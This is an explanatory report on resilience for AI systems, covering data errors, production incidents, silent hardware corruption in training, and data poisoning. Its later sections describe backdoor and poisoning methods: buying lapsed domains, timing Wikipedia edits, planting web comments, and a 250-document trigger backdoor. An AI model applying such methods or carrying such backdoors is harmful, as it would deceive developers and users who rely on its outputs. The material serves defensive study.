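# Digital operational resilience for AI systems: protecting data, assessing risk, detecting intrusions and recovering

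## What an AI system's data infrastructure is, and what resilience requires

An AI system is software that turns an input, such as a payment record or a typed question, into a prediction, a decision or a piece of text. Its core is a model, a program that gets its behaviour from patterns in example data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. The system's data infrastructure consists of the stores, pipelines, software, hardware and model files through which data reaches the system and shapes its output. A pipeline is a chain of programs that moves data from one store to another and reshapes it on the way. Operational resilience is the ability to keep a service within set limits during a disruption and to restore it afterwards. Much of the work of making an AI system resilient concerns its data infrastructure, because a fault there can change the system's answers without stopping it.

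Parts of the infrastructure usually come from other organisations. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies in seven other countries, lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as components that may each contain a weakness an attacker could exploit. The listed components that an organisation gets from outside make up its supply chain.

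As an illustration, suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and worth €500 each on average. A fraud model scores every payment, and the bank holds back those with high scores. The model catches 80% of the fraud, a share known as its recall, so on a normal day the bank stops 800 fraudulent payments and lets through the other 200, worth €100,000. If the model stopped flagging anything, the bank would let through all €500,000 of fraud each day.

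### From a payment record to a decision

Whenever a customer sends money, the bank's payment system records the amount, the time, the two accounts and perhaps the device. Before a model can learn about fraud from this record, somebody has to label it correctly as "fraud" or "genuine". Labels arrive late because a customer may take days to notice a theft and an analyst needs time to confirm it. The bank stores the labelled payments and retrains the model every Sunday on the last 90 days of them, about 90 million records including 90,000 frauds.

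During training, the model repeatedly scores past payments, and the training software compares each score with the payment's label and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, weights are the numbers that set how strongly each small processing unit influences the next. Training sets these numbers from the data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the system's logic, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies. A batch of wrong labels can shift the rule that the bank applies to every payment the following week, while a wrong entry in an ordinary customer database spoils only one customer's record. Because the window is 90 days long, the same bad labels affect twelve or thirteen successive trainings unless somebody removes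 them.

When training ends, the software writes the weights to a model file, and the bank copies that file to the machines that screen payments. Anyone who can replace the file can change the model's behaviour without touching the data. Using the model on live inputs is called inference. Another pipeline prepares each new payment by computing features, the individual traits the model uses, such as how many payments the account has sent in the past hour. The model turns the features into a score, which determines whether the payment goes through. Even a good model will give bad scores if this pipeline supplies bad features.

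Bank staff also put questions to a language model, a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Building one from scratch is far beyond a bank's means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a leading system in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and reports that the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. So the bank uses an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. An organisation can fine-tune such a model, which changes its weights by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. It can also leave the weights alone and supply documents for the model to draw on.

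The bank supplies documents through a retrieval index, a searchable collection of its policies and procedures. When an employee asks a question, the system searches the index and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. A false sentence in the index can therefore affect the very next answer, whereas a false label in the fraud data has no effect until the next Sunday's training.

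Every night the bank saves a snapshot, a copy of its data and models at that moment, and keeps it for 30 days. That is rather short compared with the 90-day training window. If someone alters a batch of fresh labels and nobody notices for 31 days, every remaining snapshot contains the alteration, and the altered labels will stay in the training data for almost two more months.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

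Security specialists classify problems by which of three properties they affect. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data or the model. Integrity means that no error or unauthorised person has changed the data or the model. Availability means that the system works when its users need it.

Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, suffered a loss of confidentiality in 2026. As Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, the company confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, a free software package that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group had planted code in the package to collect passwords and other credentials. A second group then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, a figure that comes only from the hackers.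 Reports that the theft included customers' own datasets remained unconfirmed. Meta nevertheless suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed. Neither account suggests that any model gave a wrong answer as a result of the breach.

A single fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, reduced both the availability and the integrity of its systems. Cloudflare runs a machine-learning model that scores each page request according to whether a person or an automated program (a bot) sent it. The model depends on a file of features that a database query rebuilds every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare (2025) reported that its engineers had changed the database's permissions that day. Because the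 query didn't specify which of two databases to use, it began returning entries from both. The file, which normally listed about 60 features, grew past the traffic-handling software's limit of 200.

The effect depended on the version of that software. The newer version crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages, which was a loss of availability. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which was a loss of integrity. Sites with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. This second failure produced no error pages, so counting them would not have revealed it. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers.

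The zero scores were a silent failure, in which a system stays available but produces wrong outputs. The invented bank could have the same problem and struggle to notice it. Only one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, so a broken model that passed every payment as genuine would still classify 99.9% of payments correctly and run as fast as before.

### Accidents and attacks

An accidental error is a change that nobody intended to be harmful, such as an analyst's wrong label or the damage from a failing disk or careless query. Deliberate tampering is a change made to alter what the system does. It includes data poisoning, which means planting bad data to make a model misbehave. The difference matters a great deal to the police and to an insurer, but much less for training the model, because either cause can produce the same bad data. For example, a bug in a script or a bribed employee could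 flip the same 5,000 fraud labels in the bank's store to "genuine", and Sunday's training would receive the same data in both cases.

The people responding to a failure cannot always tell whether an attack or an internal error caused it. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The database cluster was receiving its update gradually, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on where it ran, and the network kept recovering and failing again in a way that did not look like an internal error. The company's status page, which runs on another provider's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. The engineers fixed the problem as they would have after sabotage, by stopping distribution of the bad file and restoring an earlier one they knew to be good.

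Incidents in European finance are another reason for a programme not to look only for attackers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on the computer systems of financial firms, requires those firms to report major incidents, and the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 of them. System failures caused half and human error 12%, with some overlap because a firm could name several causes. Firms classed 10% of the incidents as cybersecurity-related. These percentages don't measure how much harm each kind of incident did. They probably also miss most silent failures, since firms classified the great majority of incidents as major because of downtime or the number of customers and transactions affected, and a model whose errors go unnoticed causes no downtime.

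Many of the same controls protect against both accidental faults and attacks. The NSA recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes, because they expose corruption as well as tampering. But an intruder with enough access might also edit the list of hashes to hide the tampering, which a failing disk would not do. A single programme therefore makes sense so long as its designers test each control against someone trying to get round it.

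### What resilience adds to security

Security measures aim to keep out intruders and errors, while resilience planning assumes that some will get through anyway. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, distinguishes rules about whether an AI system is fit to be relied upon from rules about whether the service survives when the system is not. An important service can depend entirely on a model that is accurate, fair and well documented, yet have no rehearsed way to continue without it.

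On this view, firms should protect the service, which can fail even when its computers are running perfectly. The European Supervisory Authorities note that during the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, major banks' data centres kept running on backup generators. Many customers still could not pay, because internet connections were down and card terminals had lost power or their connection. Shelby is concerned with the reverse case, in which the service appears healthy but its model has gradually started giving wrong answers. Monitoring only for outages would miss this problem. Shelby therefore wants firms to extend their impact tolerances, the limits they set in advance on acceptable disruption, to cover wrong answers as well as downtime.

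Bengio and colleagues group resilience measures under four functions. They define them for whole societies facing shocks from AI, but the scheme carries over to a single organisation without much strain:

| Function | Meaning | At the invented bank (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Make a shock less likely or less severe before it comes | Only three named people can change fraud labels in bulk |
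| Absorb | Keep critical functions going during the shock | If the fraud model fails, simple fixed rules hold large payments to new payees |
| Recover | Restore normal function afterwards | Staff restore a clean snapshot, then recheck payments that the faulty model passed |
| Adapt | Change the system so that it is less vulnerable next time | Sunday's training no longer starts if the share of fraud labels has shifted sharply |

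The functions overlap, and one measure can serve several. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes a similar list in its definition of *cyber resiliency*, which is the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions affecting systems that use computing resources. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most such measures are for AI, so the case for them rests largely on experience with other technology.

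On 27 February 2025, a rare hardware fault in a storage system stopped T2, through which banks in the euro area settle payments with one another, for about ten hours. The Eurosystem, the group of central banks that runs T2, switched to a second site but ran comprehensive checks on the integrity of the data before reopening, according to the European Supervisory Authorities. An AI service needs the same checks before it restarts, because restoring a model with damaged data or weights replaces an outage with a silent failure.

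### Assessing risk and watching for intruders

No organisation can guard every store and pipeline equally, but risk assessment and intrusion detection help it decide where to focus. Risk assessment means identifying what could harm a service and estimating how likely and how severe each harm would be. Intrusion detection means monitoring computers, networks and accounts for signs of unauthorised activity.

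The risk assessment identifies where an intruder could do the most damage, and so where monitoring is worthwhile. Monitoring then provides evidence of what happens on the network, which assessors can use to correct estimates that began as informed guesses. The NSA likewise advises organisations to assess risk continuously and to learn from security incidents.

Suppose the bank ranks its store of fraud labels near the top of the list because a change there reaches the model every Sunday. It starts to log every edit and sets an alert for edits at unusual hours. Three weeks later, an alert leads to a former contractor's account that still has permission to change labels. The edits came from an old scheduled job and were harmless. But the bank had assumed that only current staff could reach the store, so it now has to raise its estimate of the likelihood of tampering and search its other stores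 for similar accounts.

Intrusion detection looks for unauthorised activity, so it misses faults caused by authorised changes, and the assessment must allow for this. Cloudflare's outage began with a permissions change that its own engineers made deliberately, as part of an effort to improve security. That change would not have triggered alerts on accounts or networks. Catching such a fault requires checks on the data itself, such as a test that rejects a feature file of the wrong size before it reaches the machines that use it.

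## How accidental errors cause harm

Most accidental data errors don't stop any program from running. A payment system or labelling tool passes on a value that is correctly formatted but has the wrong meaning, and the model scores it like any other value. The invented bank's fraud model illustrates how such a value leads to a wrong decision. All the bank's figures are illustrative.

### From an upstream change to a wrong decision

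The bank's payment systems send amounts in cents, and the pipeline divides them by 100 to get euros. Then the mobile app team releases a version that sends euros instead. The pipeline still divides by 100, so a €500 payment reaches the model as €5. No program rejects the value, because people do send each other €5. Such small payments were rarely fraudulent in the training data, so the model gives this one a low fraud score and the bank lets it through.

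Suppose a tenth of the fraud, 100 payments a day, comes through the app, and recall on those payments falls from 80% to 30%. The model still catches 720 of the other 900 frauds, but only 30 of these 100. That makes 750 a day instead of 800, so overall recall falls from 80% to 75%. The 50 additional missed frauds cost €25,000 a day.

A changed format can be harder to spot because it does damage only some of the time. If a supplier of account records switches from day-month to month-day order, the bank's software reads an account opened on 3 April as opened on 4 March. The account looks a month older, and therefore safer, than it is. Dates after the 12th of the month produce an impossible month and an error message, so the engineers may fix those records and assume the rest are fine.

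Other errors come from missing metadata, the information that describes data, such as its currency, time zone or origin. Without a currency code, a payment of 50,000 yen (roughly €300) looks like one of €50,000, and the bank delays a legitimate payment. Labels also need metadata. The bank's data store marks a payment as "genuine" until somebody reports it as fraud. If the record lacks the date on which an analyst confirmed the label, the training software cannot distinguish "genuine" from "not checked yet", and the model learns to treat the newest kinds of fraud as harmless.

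Duplicates often come from retries. A pipeline loses its connection halfway through writing a batch, starts again and writes half the records twice. The count of payments in the past hour doubles for some accounts, so an ordinary customer looks like a thief emptying an account. In training, the repeated payments carry twice the weight they should. If one copy lands in the training data and the other in the bank's test data, the model is tested on payments it was trained on, and its result looks too good.

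A model trained on wrong labels learns to repeat the mistake, and its decisions can then hide the error. Suppose an update to the analysts' software files one type of scam under "customer dispute", which the pipeline treats as a genuine payment. After a few Sunday retrainings, the model stops flagging that scam. The analysts mostly review payments the model flagged, so they now see the scam only when a victim complains, and fewer correct labels reach the next training.

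A model can be wrong even when every record is accurate. If the bank buys a competitor whose customers are mostly students, the model has to assess people whose habits are missing from its training data. This is data drift, a change over time that makes the input data differ from the training data. No single record will look faulty, but statistical tests can compare new inputs with old ones.

### Why uptime monitoring misses these errors

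Uptime monitoring checks whether computers respond, how quickly, and how often they return an error. In the app example, all three measurements stay normal. The scores now predict fraud less well, but the bank learns which transactions were fraudulent only days later, when customers report thefts. Overall accuracy barely changes because fraud is so rare. Leaving false alarms aside, it falls from 99.980% to 99.975%.

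Counting the frauds that the model catches works better, but it is slow. If frauds arrive independently, the daily count of about 800 will vary by roughly 28 (the square root of 800) by chance, so a drop of 50 could just be a quiet day. Over a week, the expected drop is 350 and the chance variation is about 75, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. By then the bank has lost €175,000, and it still has to wait for the last few days' labels.

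### Two production cases

In May 2022, Unity, which makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside them, told investors about two such faults. In *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive John Riccitiello said that a platform fault had made Audience Pinpointer, the company's ad-targeting tool, less accurate. He said that part of the training data had also lost its value, partly because Unity had taken in bad data from a large customer. Revenue in the division that includes advertising started the year strongly, then slowed sharply in February and March.

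Unity put the damage at about $110 million for 2022 but did not say how much each fault caused. According to Unity's *U Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), the company lowered its revenue forecast for the year to between $1,350 million and $1,425 million, so the loss came to about 8% of expected annual revenue. Unity expected some of the loss to continue into the autumn because staff had to rebuild the data, then retrain and improve the models, and then wait for advertisers to spend more again. The work also delayed new products. Riccitiello did not explain in the remarks how the company had found the faults, but he promised new monitoring, alerting and recovery systems for data problems, which suggests that the existing ones were inadequate.

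Anthropic was more forthcoming about detection after three bugs made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the trouble began on 5 August, when its systems started wrongly sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

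These percentages understate the effect on some customers, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the episode.

Two more bugs appeared in late August. A wrong setting on one type of server occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. The other bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among the most likely ones. Some of Anthropic's calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped. Engineers had added a workaround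 for this symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. That fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Users began complaining about a decline in Claude's output quality in early August, but the complaints looked like the normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing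 on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Its status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the whole incident as resolved on 17 September.

Anthropic has since committed to running quality tests continuously on its live systems. The bank could do something similar by sending a few hundred test payments with known labels through its live system every day. The test payments would have to start in the app, because any that entered the pipeline after the faulty conversion would score normally.

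### Silent data corruption

Hardware can also spoil data that arrived intact. In silent data corruption, faulty hardware computes a wrong result without signalling an error. Memory usually has error-correcting codes, extra bits used to detect and repair small errors in stored data. But these codes don't cover errors that occur during a calculation, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. For example, a chip with a worn or badly made circuit can multiply two numbers, return the wrong product and keep running.

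The danger of silent data corruption grows with the number of chips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's six made up about 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Meta's count can't include corruption that never stopped the job.

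A more recent count from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, does include it. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation). At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days, which is close to Google's old estimate. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure in training.

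### What faulty machines do to a model

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the software measures the model's error as a single number, the loss, and works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change to reduce the loss. These proposed changes make up the gradient. A wrong multiplication during a step can alter the gradient and therefore the weights.

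Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud platform's tests because of silent corruption, and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair ran the same training with every operation in a fixed order, so any difference between them came from the fault. Because errors build up as one calculation feeds the next, they repeatedly overwrote the faulty machine's values with the healthy machine's to measure the errors separately.

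They first tested individual blocks of calculation, measuring the mismatch frequency, which is the share of values in a block's output that are wrong. Three machines made no errors in this test. Of the other twelve, the worst got 2.9% of values wrong in one type of calculation, while six never exceeded one in a hundred million. The errors came in bursts, and some were huge. On several machines, the wrong values at the worst moment differed from the right ones by an average of more than 100 times the right value.

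Much of this washed out by the end of a step. If *g* is the healthy machine's gradient and *g′* the faulty machine's, the noise in the gradient is

‖*g′* − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. On the worst machine this ratio peaked at 5.1%. On the median machine it peaked at 0.8%.

The researchers then let the errors accumulate. The loss stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy machine. One machine matched its partner exactly for about 450 steps before it began to diverge. Such drift does not clearly do harm. When the team fine-tuned an existing model on six sets of multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy one's. On one set, their answers typically differed from the healthy model's on about 5% of questions, less than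 the 6.7% that changed when a healthy machine was given the training data in a different order.

Occasional spikes in the loss were more dangerous. On some machines the loss jumped partway through fine-tuning and then settled again. On another it jumped near the end, and the finished model got every question in that set wrong.

The experiment may understate the problem because stopping to compare values reduced the load on the machines, and some faults appear only under heavy load. One machine rarely erred while the researchers checked every block, but its gradient was wrong at every step once they checked only the gradients. On the other hand, each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, whereas in a large run a single bad machine does only a small part of the work.

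### Finding the faulty chip

Engineers rarely suspect a chip first when quality drops. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes the usual way of detecting faults as waiting for a process to time out or stop. A GPU that calculates wrongly at full speed causes neither. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a job that ByteDance engineers ran ten times from the same saved state. The loss spiked in six runs and stayed normal in four, and the later spikes came at different steps from the earlier ones. A software bug would normally recur at the same point. Even so, engineers who see such symptoms often spend days or weeks searching the code before they suspect the hardware.

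Testing chips before use misses many defects. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices, many of which fail only on particular operations and numbers. The defective GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal. Only a quarter of the faults the team tracked appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% emerged around a year after it.

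Engineers run SDCHunter, a diagnostic system, when they notice something odd. It divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares short hashes of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. A mismatch shows which group of machines to remove, so training can resume within an hour while engineers look for the defective GPU. SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs. It slows the job by less than 4% while the diagnostic is running.

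Lei and colleagues built a detector, Aegis, that works throughout training. Part of it relies on an old trick for checking the multiplication of two tables of numbers, A and B. Let **1** be a column of ones, so that multiplying a table by it adds up each row. Then

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

and the software can calculate the row totals in two ways and compare them. Ma and colleagues had found such checks unreliable on their machines. Training usually uses 16-bit numbers, whose rounding errors can look like faults or hide them. Aegis keeps its totals in 32-bit form, and when a total looks wrong it repeats the multiplication during a moment when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It also exploits the fact that training software often calculates the same thing twice to save memory, which provides a second answer to compare at little extra cost.

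Aegis slowed production training by 0.86%. In a separate test on eight machines with known faults, it caught all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostics, which take hours, caught two. It is known to have missed one faulty GPU, whose error fell outside the calculations it monitors. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second as engineers removed bad GPUs.

### Repairing a corrupted step

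The usual repair is to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training, which loses all the training done since. If the corruption began before the checkpoint was saved, that copy is corrupted too.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested a method that takes less computation because it repeats only the latest step. They deliberately flipped bits in the multiplications of a single GPU while it trained small language models. Faults that corrupted the gradient often caused a sudden jump in the size of the weight update, so their software checks for such jumps and recalculates the step when it finds one. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.26 without faults, 3.34 with faults, and 3.26 with faults and recalculation. Without recalculation, each fault set training back about 30 to 40 steps. Checking for jumps added about 1% to the running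 time.

They also found that a common safeguard can make a fault more harmful. Training software usually "clips" a gradient that is too large by multiplying it by a limit divided by the gradient's size. If a fault makes the size infinite, the multiplier is zero and so the whole gradient becomes zero. In a job spread over thousands of GPUs, one faulty chip could waste the work that all of them did in that step.

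*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a defence based on where faults do lasting damage. Within the forward calculation, the most damaging errors were in the part that determines which earlier words the model attends to. They barely moved the loss at first but left the largest change by the end of training. TrainSDC therefore performs that part twice and compares the results. Elsewhere in the forward calculation, it checks for values of unusual size. If either check fails, it repeats the step.

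TrainSDC scales gradients so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a gradient than to make it enormous. Computers store part of each number as an exponent. Changing a high exponent bit from 0 to 1 can make the number enormous, while changing it from 1 to 0 makes it tiny. Gradients are mostly small, so many of their exponent bits are 0. TrainSDC multiplies them all by 2<sup>15</sup> during the calculation, which turns more of those bits to 1, and divides by the same number before updating the weights.

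Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on two models of about a billion weights or fewer, with 813 fault events in each run. When each event corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training broke down completely, while protected training finished with a loss within 0.001 of the fault-free result. The protection slowed one model's training by 1.65% and the other's by 6.76%. A version of Altenbernd and colleagues' detector slowed training by 11% to 12% in the same comparison, far more than the 1% its developers had measured, so such overheads evidently depend considerably on the model and the implementation. When a fault corrupted only ten values, TrainSDC's check for unusual sizes, used on its own, detected only 35% of test faults in one model and 15% in the other.

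### What injected faults can and cannot show

Researchers inject faults so that they know exactly what went wrong and when. They can place the same fault in different parts of a calculation, repeat it hundreds of times and count how often a detector misses it. They can do none of this with real faults. When Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one defective GPU, it went wrong only once.

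Fault-injection experiments are only as realistic as their designers' assumptions. TrainSDC's tests assume that a fault occurs once and does not return, but every incident that Aegis detected came from a lasting defect in a GPU, which could cause another error when a step is repeated. In one case, Lei and colleagues traced a regular pattern of errors, mostly in groups of four neighbouring values, to a single unit of the chip. Altenbernd and colleagues and the TrainSDC team both switched off their injected faults while repeating a step, so the second attempt was free of them. Real defects are intermittent, so a repeat on the same GPU would often succeed too, but these experiments don't measure how often. They also can't show how frequently faults occur, because the researchers chose the rate. Altenbernd and colleagues describe theirs as a stress test.

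Zheng and colleagues tried several detectors on both kinds of fault:

| Method | Real defective GPUs found | Injected faults found | Slowdown in the injection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss or the size of the gradient | 25% | 16–17% | 0% |
| Checking the optimiser's running averages against calculated limits | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3.9% |
| Recording and comparing every value | 100% | 100% | over 1,000% |

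The methods rank in the same order in both columns, which is some reason to trust injection for comparing them, but the percentages from injection don't predict those on real GPUs. SDCHunter's 100% probably also overstates its performance, because the real GPUs in the test appear to be the 40 that SDCHunter itself had found.

Simulating chips in more detail may narrow the gap. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* uses three million simulator-hours to inject faults into individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU and learn which patterns of wrong bits they produce. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that heavy training loads can activate defects in marginal chips that would probably pass the factory's stress tests, a problem that simulating a single fault cannot settle.

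Chip errors are a much smaller risk for the bank than for ByteDance. If the bank trains the fraud model on eight GPUs for ten hours every Sunday, it uses 4,160 GPU-hours a year, and at ByteDance's rate it would have less than one incident every four centuries on average. That figure is very rough, since the bank's GPUs may be older or less carefully screened. For more assurance, the bank could train the model on two separate sets of machines, with every random choice and the order of operations fixed, and compare hashes of the two model files. This would double the computing bill for training, and it would not detect a wrong unit or a wrong label, because both models would be trained on the same bad data.

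## How deliberate tampering causes harm

Deliberate tampering reaches a model by the same routes as accidental errors, but an attacker can choose which records to change. Large models tolerate a lot of random noise in their training data. However, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which a tiny amount of carefully chosen bad data taught a model a specific mistake.

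Attackers often want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, a date or a folder name. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably never use it, so a backdoored model can pass every ordinary test.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What changes | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | The ability to post on, edit or buy a website | Text or images that developers download for training | Developers who use the data, and their models' users |
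| Bought or contracted data | A job at the supplier, or a stolen password | Examples and labels for training | The supplier's customers |
| Retrieval index | Permission to add or edit a document | Passages the model receives with a question | People who ask about that subject |
| Shared models | A public account for sharing models, or write access to a model file | The model's weights | Anyone who runs that copy |
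| Software packages | Control of a package's release process | Code that runs alongside the model | Every organisation that installs that version |
| Hardware | Access to the chips or to the software that controls them | The results of calculations | Everyone whose work runs on the machine |

### Public web data

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images separately. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses.

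Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domain names to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. Each of these datasets lists hundreds of millions of images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of every dataset in the study and more than 0.5% of the most vulnerable. The researchers bought a few of the lapsed names, served no images from them, and counted the requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

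Tampering with such small shares of the training data can be enough to change how a model behaves. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter classify a harmless picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

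Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which it was publishing twice a month. The process took nearly a day and copied articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before the article was copied would stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon removed it from the live page.

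The researchers estimated in 2023 that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. They calculated the figure from how long editors had taken to undo past vandalism, and made no edits themselves. The calculation leaves out account bans and limits on rapid editing, which would make anything near 6.5% very hard to reach. It also assumes only one attempt per article, so it probably understates the danger to a few targeted pages. The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

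The team searched two of the image datasets and found no signs that anyone had already carried out the domain attack. Since then, the maintainers of six datasets have published hashes of their images, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed.

An attacker doesn't need to buy a domain if a website accepts comments from visitors. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text used to train language models, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of those pages, they swapped real comments for planted ones and ran the pages through an openly published cleaning process. The comment survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5%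 of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that a given page would carry a planted comment into the training data was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, so comments could reach about twice as many documents as Wikipedia supplies. But the estimate assumes that websites' own spam defences stop nothing, and commercial developers may filter more strictly.

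### How much poison a language model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack succeeds. Earlier research had measured poison as a percentage, which made large models look safer because an attacker would have to plant far more text to reach the same share.

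Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish into each training set. They ran each combination three times with different random choices.

The researchers tested each model by comparing the perplexity of the text it produced with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and is very high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100, it failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning them took no more documents. For a model with 13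 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The team also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They used a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When the team continued training on only clean data for at least 1,700 steps, this backdoor slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had spread the poison through the training, but they had too few runs to explain the pattern. They didn't measure fading for the gibberish backdoor.

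The main limit of these experiments is that the backdoor in the 72 models only produced gibberish. An attacker could use it to make a model useless on a chosen subject, but users would notice, and the attacker would gain no other control. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a helpful assistant. They write that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data.

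Graf and colleagues used the figure of 250 poisoned documents to estimate that an attacker would have to post comments on between 100,000 and a million pages, a number that automated posting could reach. The estimate may make the attack look easier than it is, because the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents used to train the 72 models averaged 1,680 tokens.

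Post-training also removed most of the effect that Graf and colleagues measured. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time before post-training, against 52.5% for a model trained without the comments. Post-training on ordinary instructions and answers shrank this gap from 19 percentage points to less than three, though the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

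### Backdoors that run commands

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent, a system in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could give an attacker control of an agent, even if the developer's post-training was clean.

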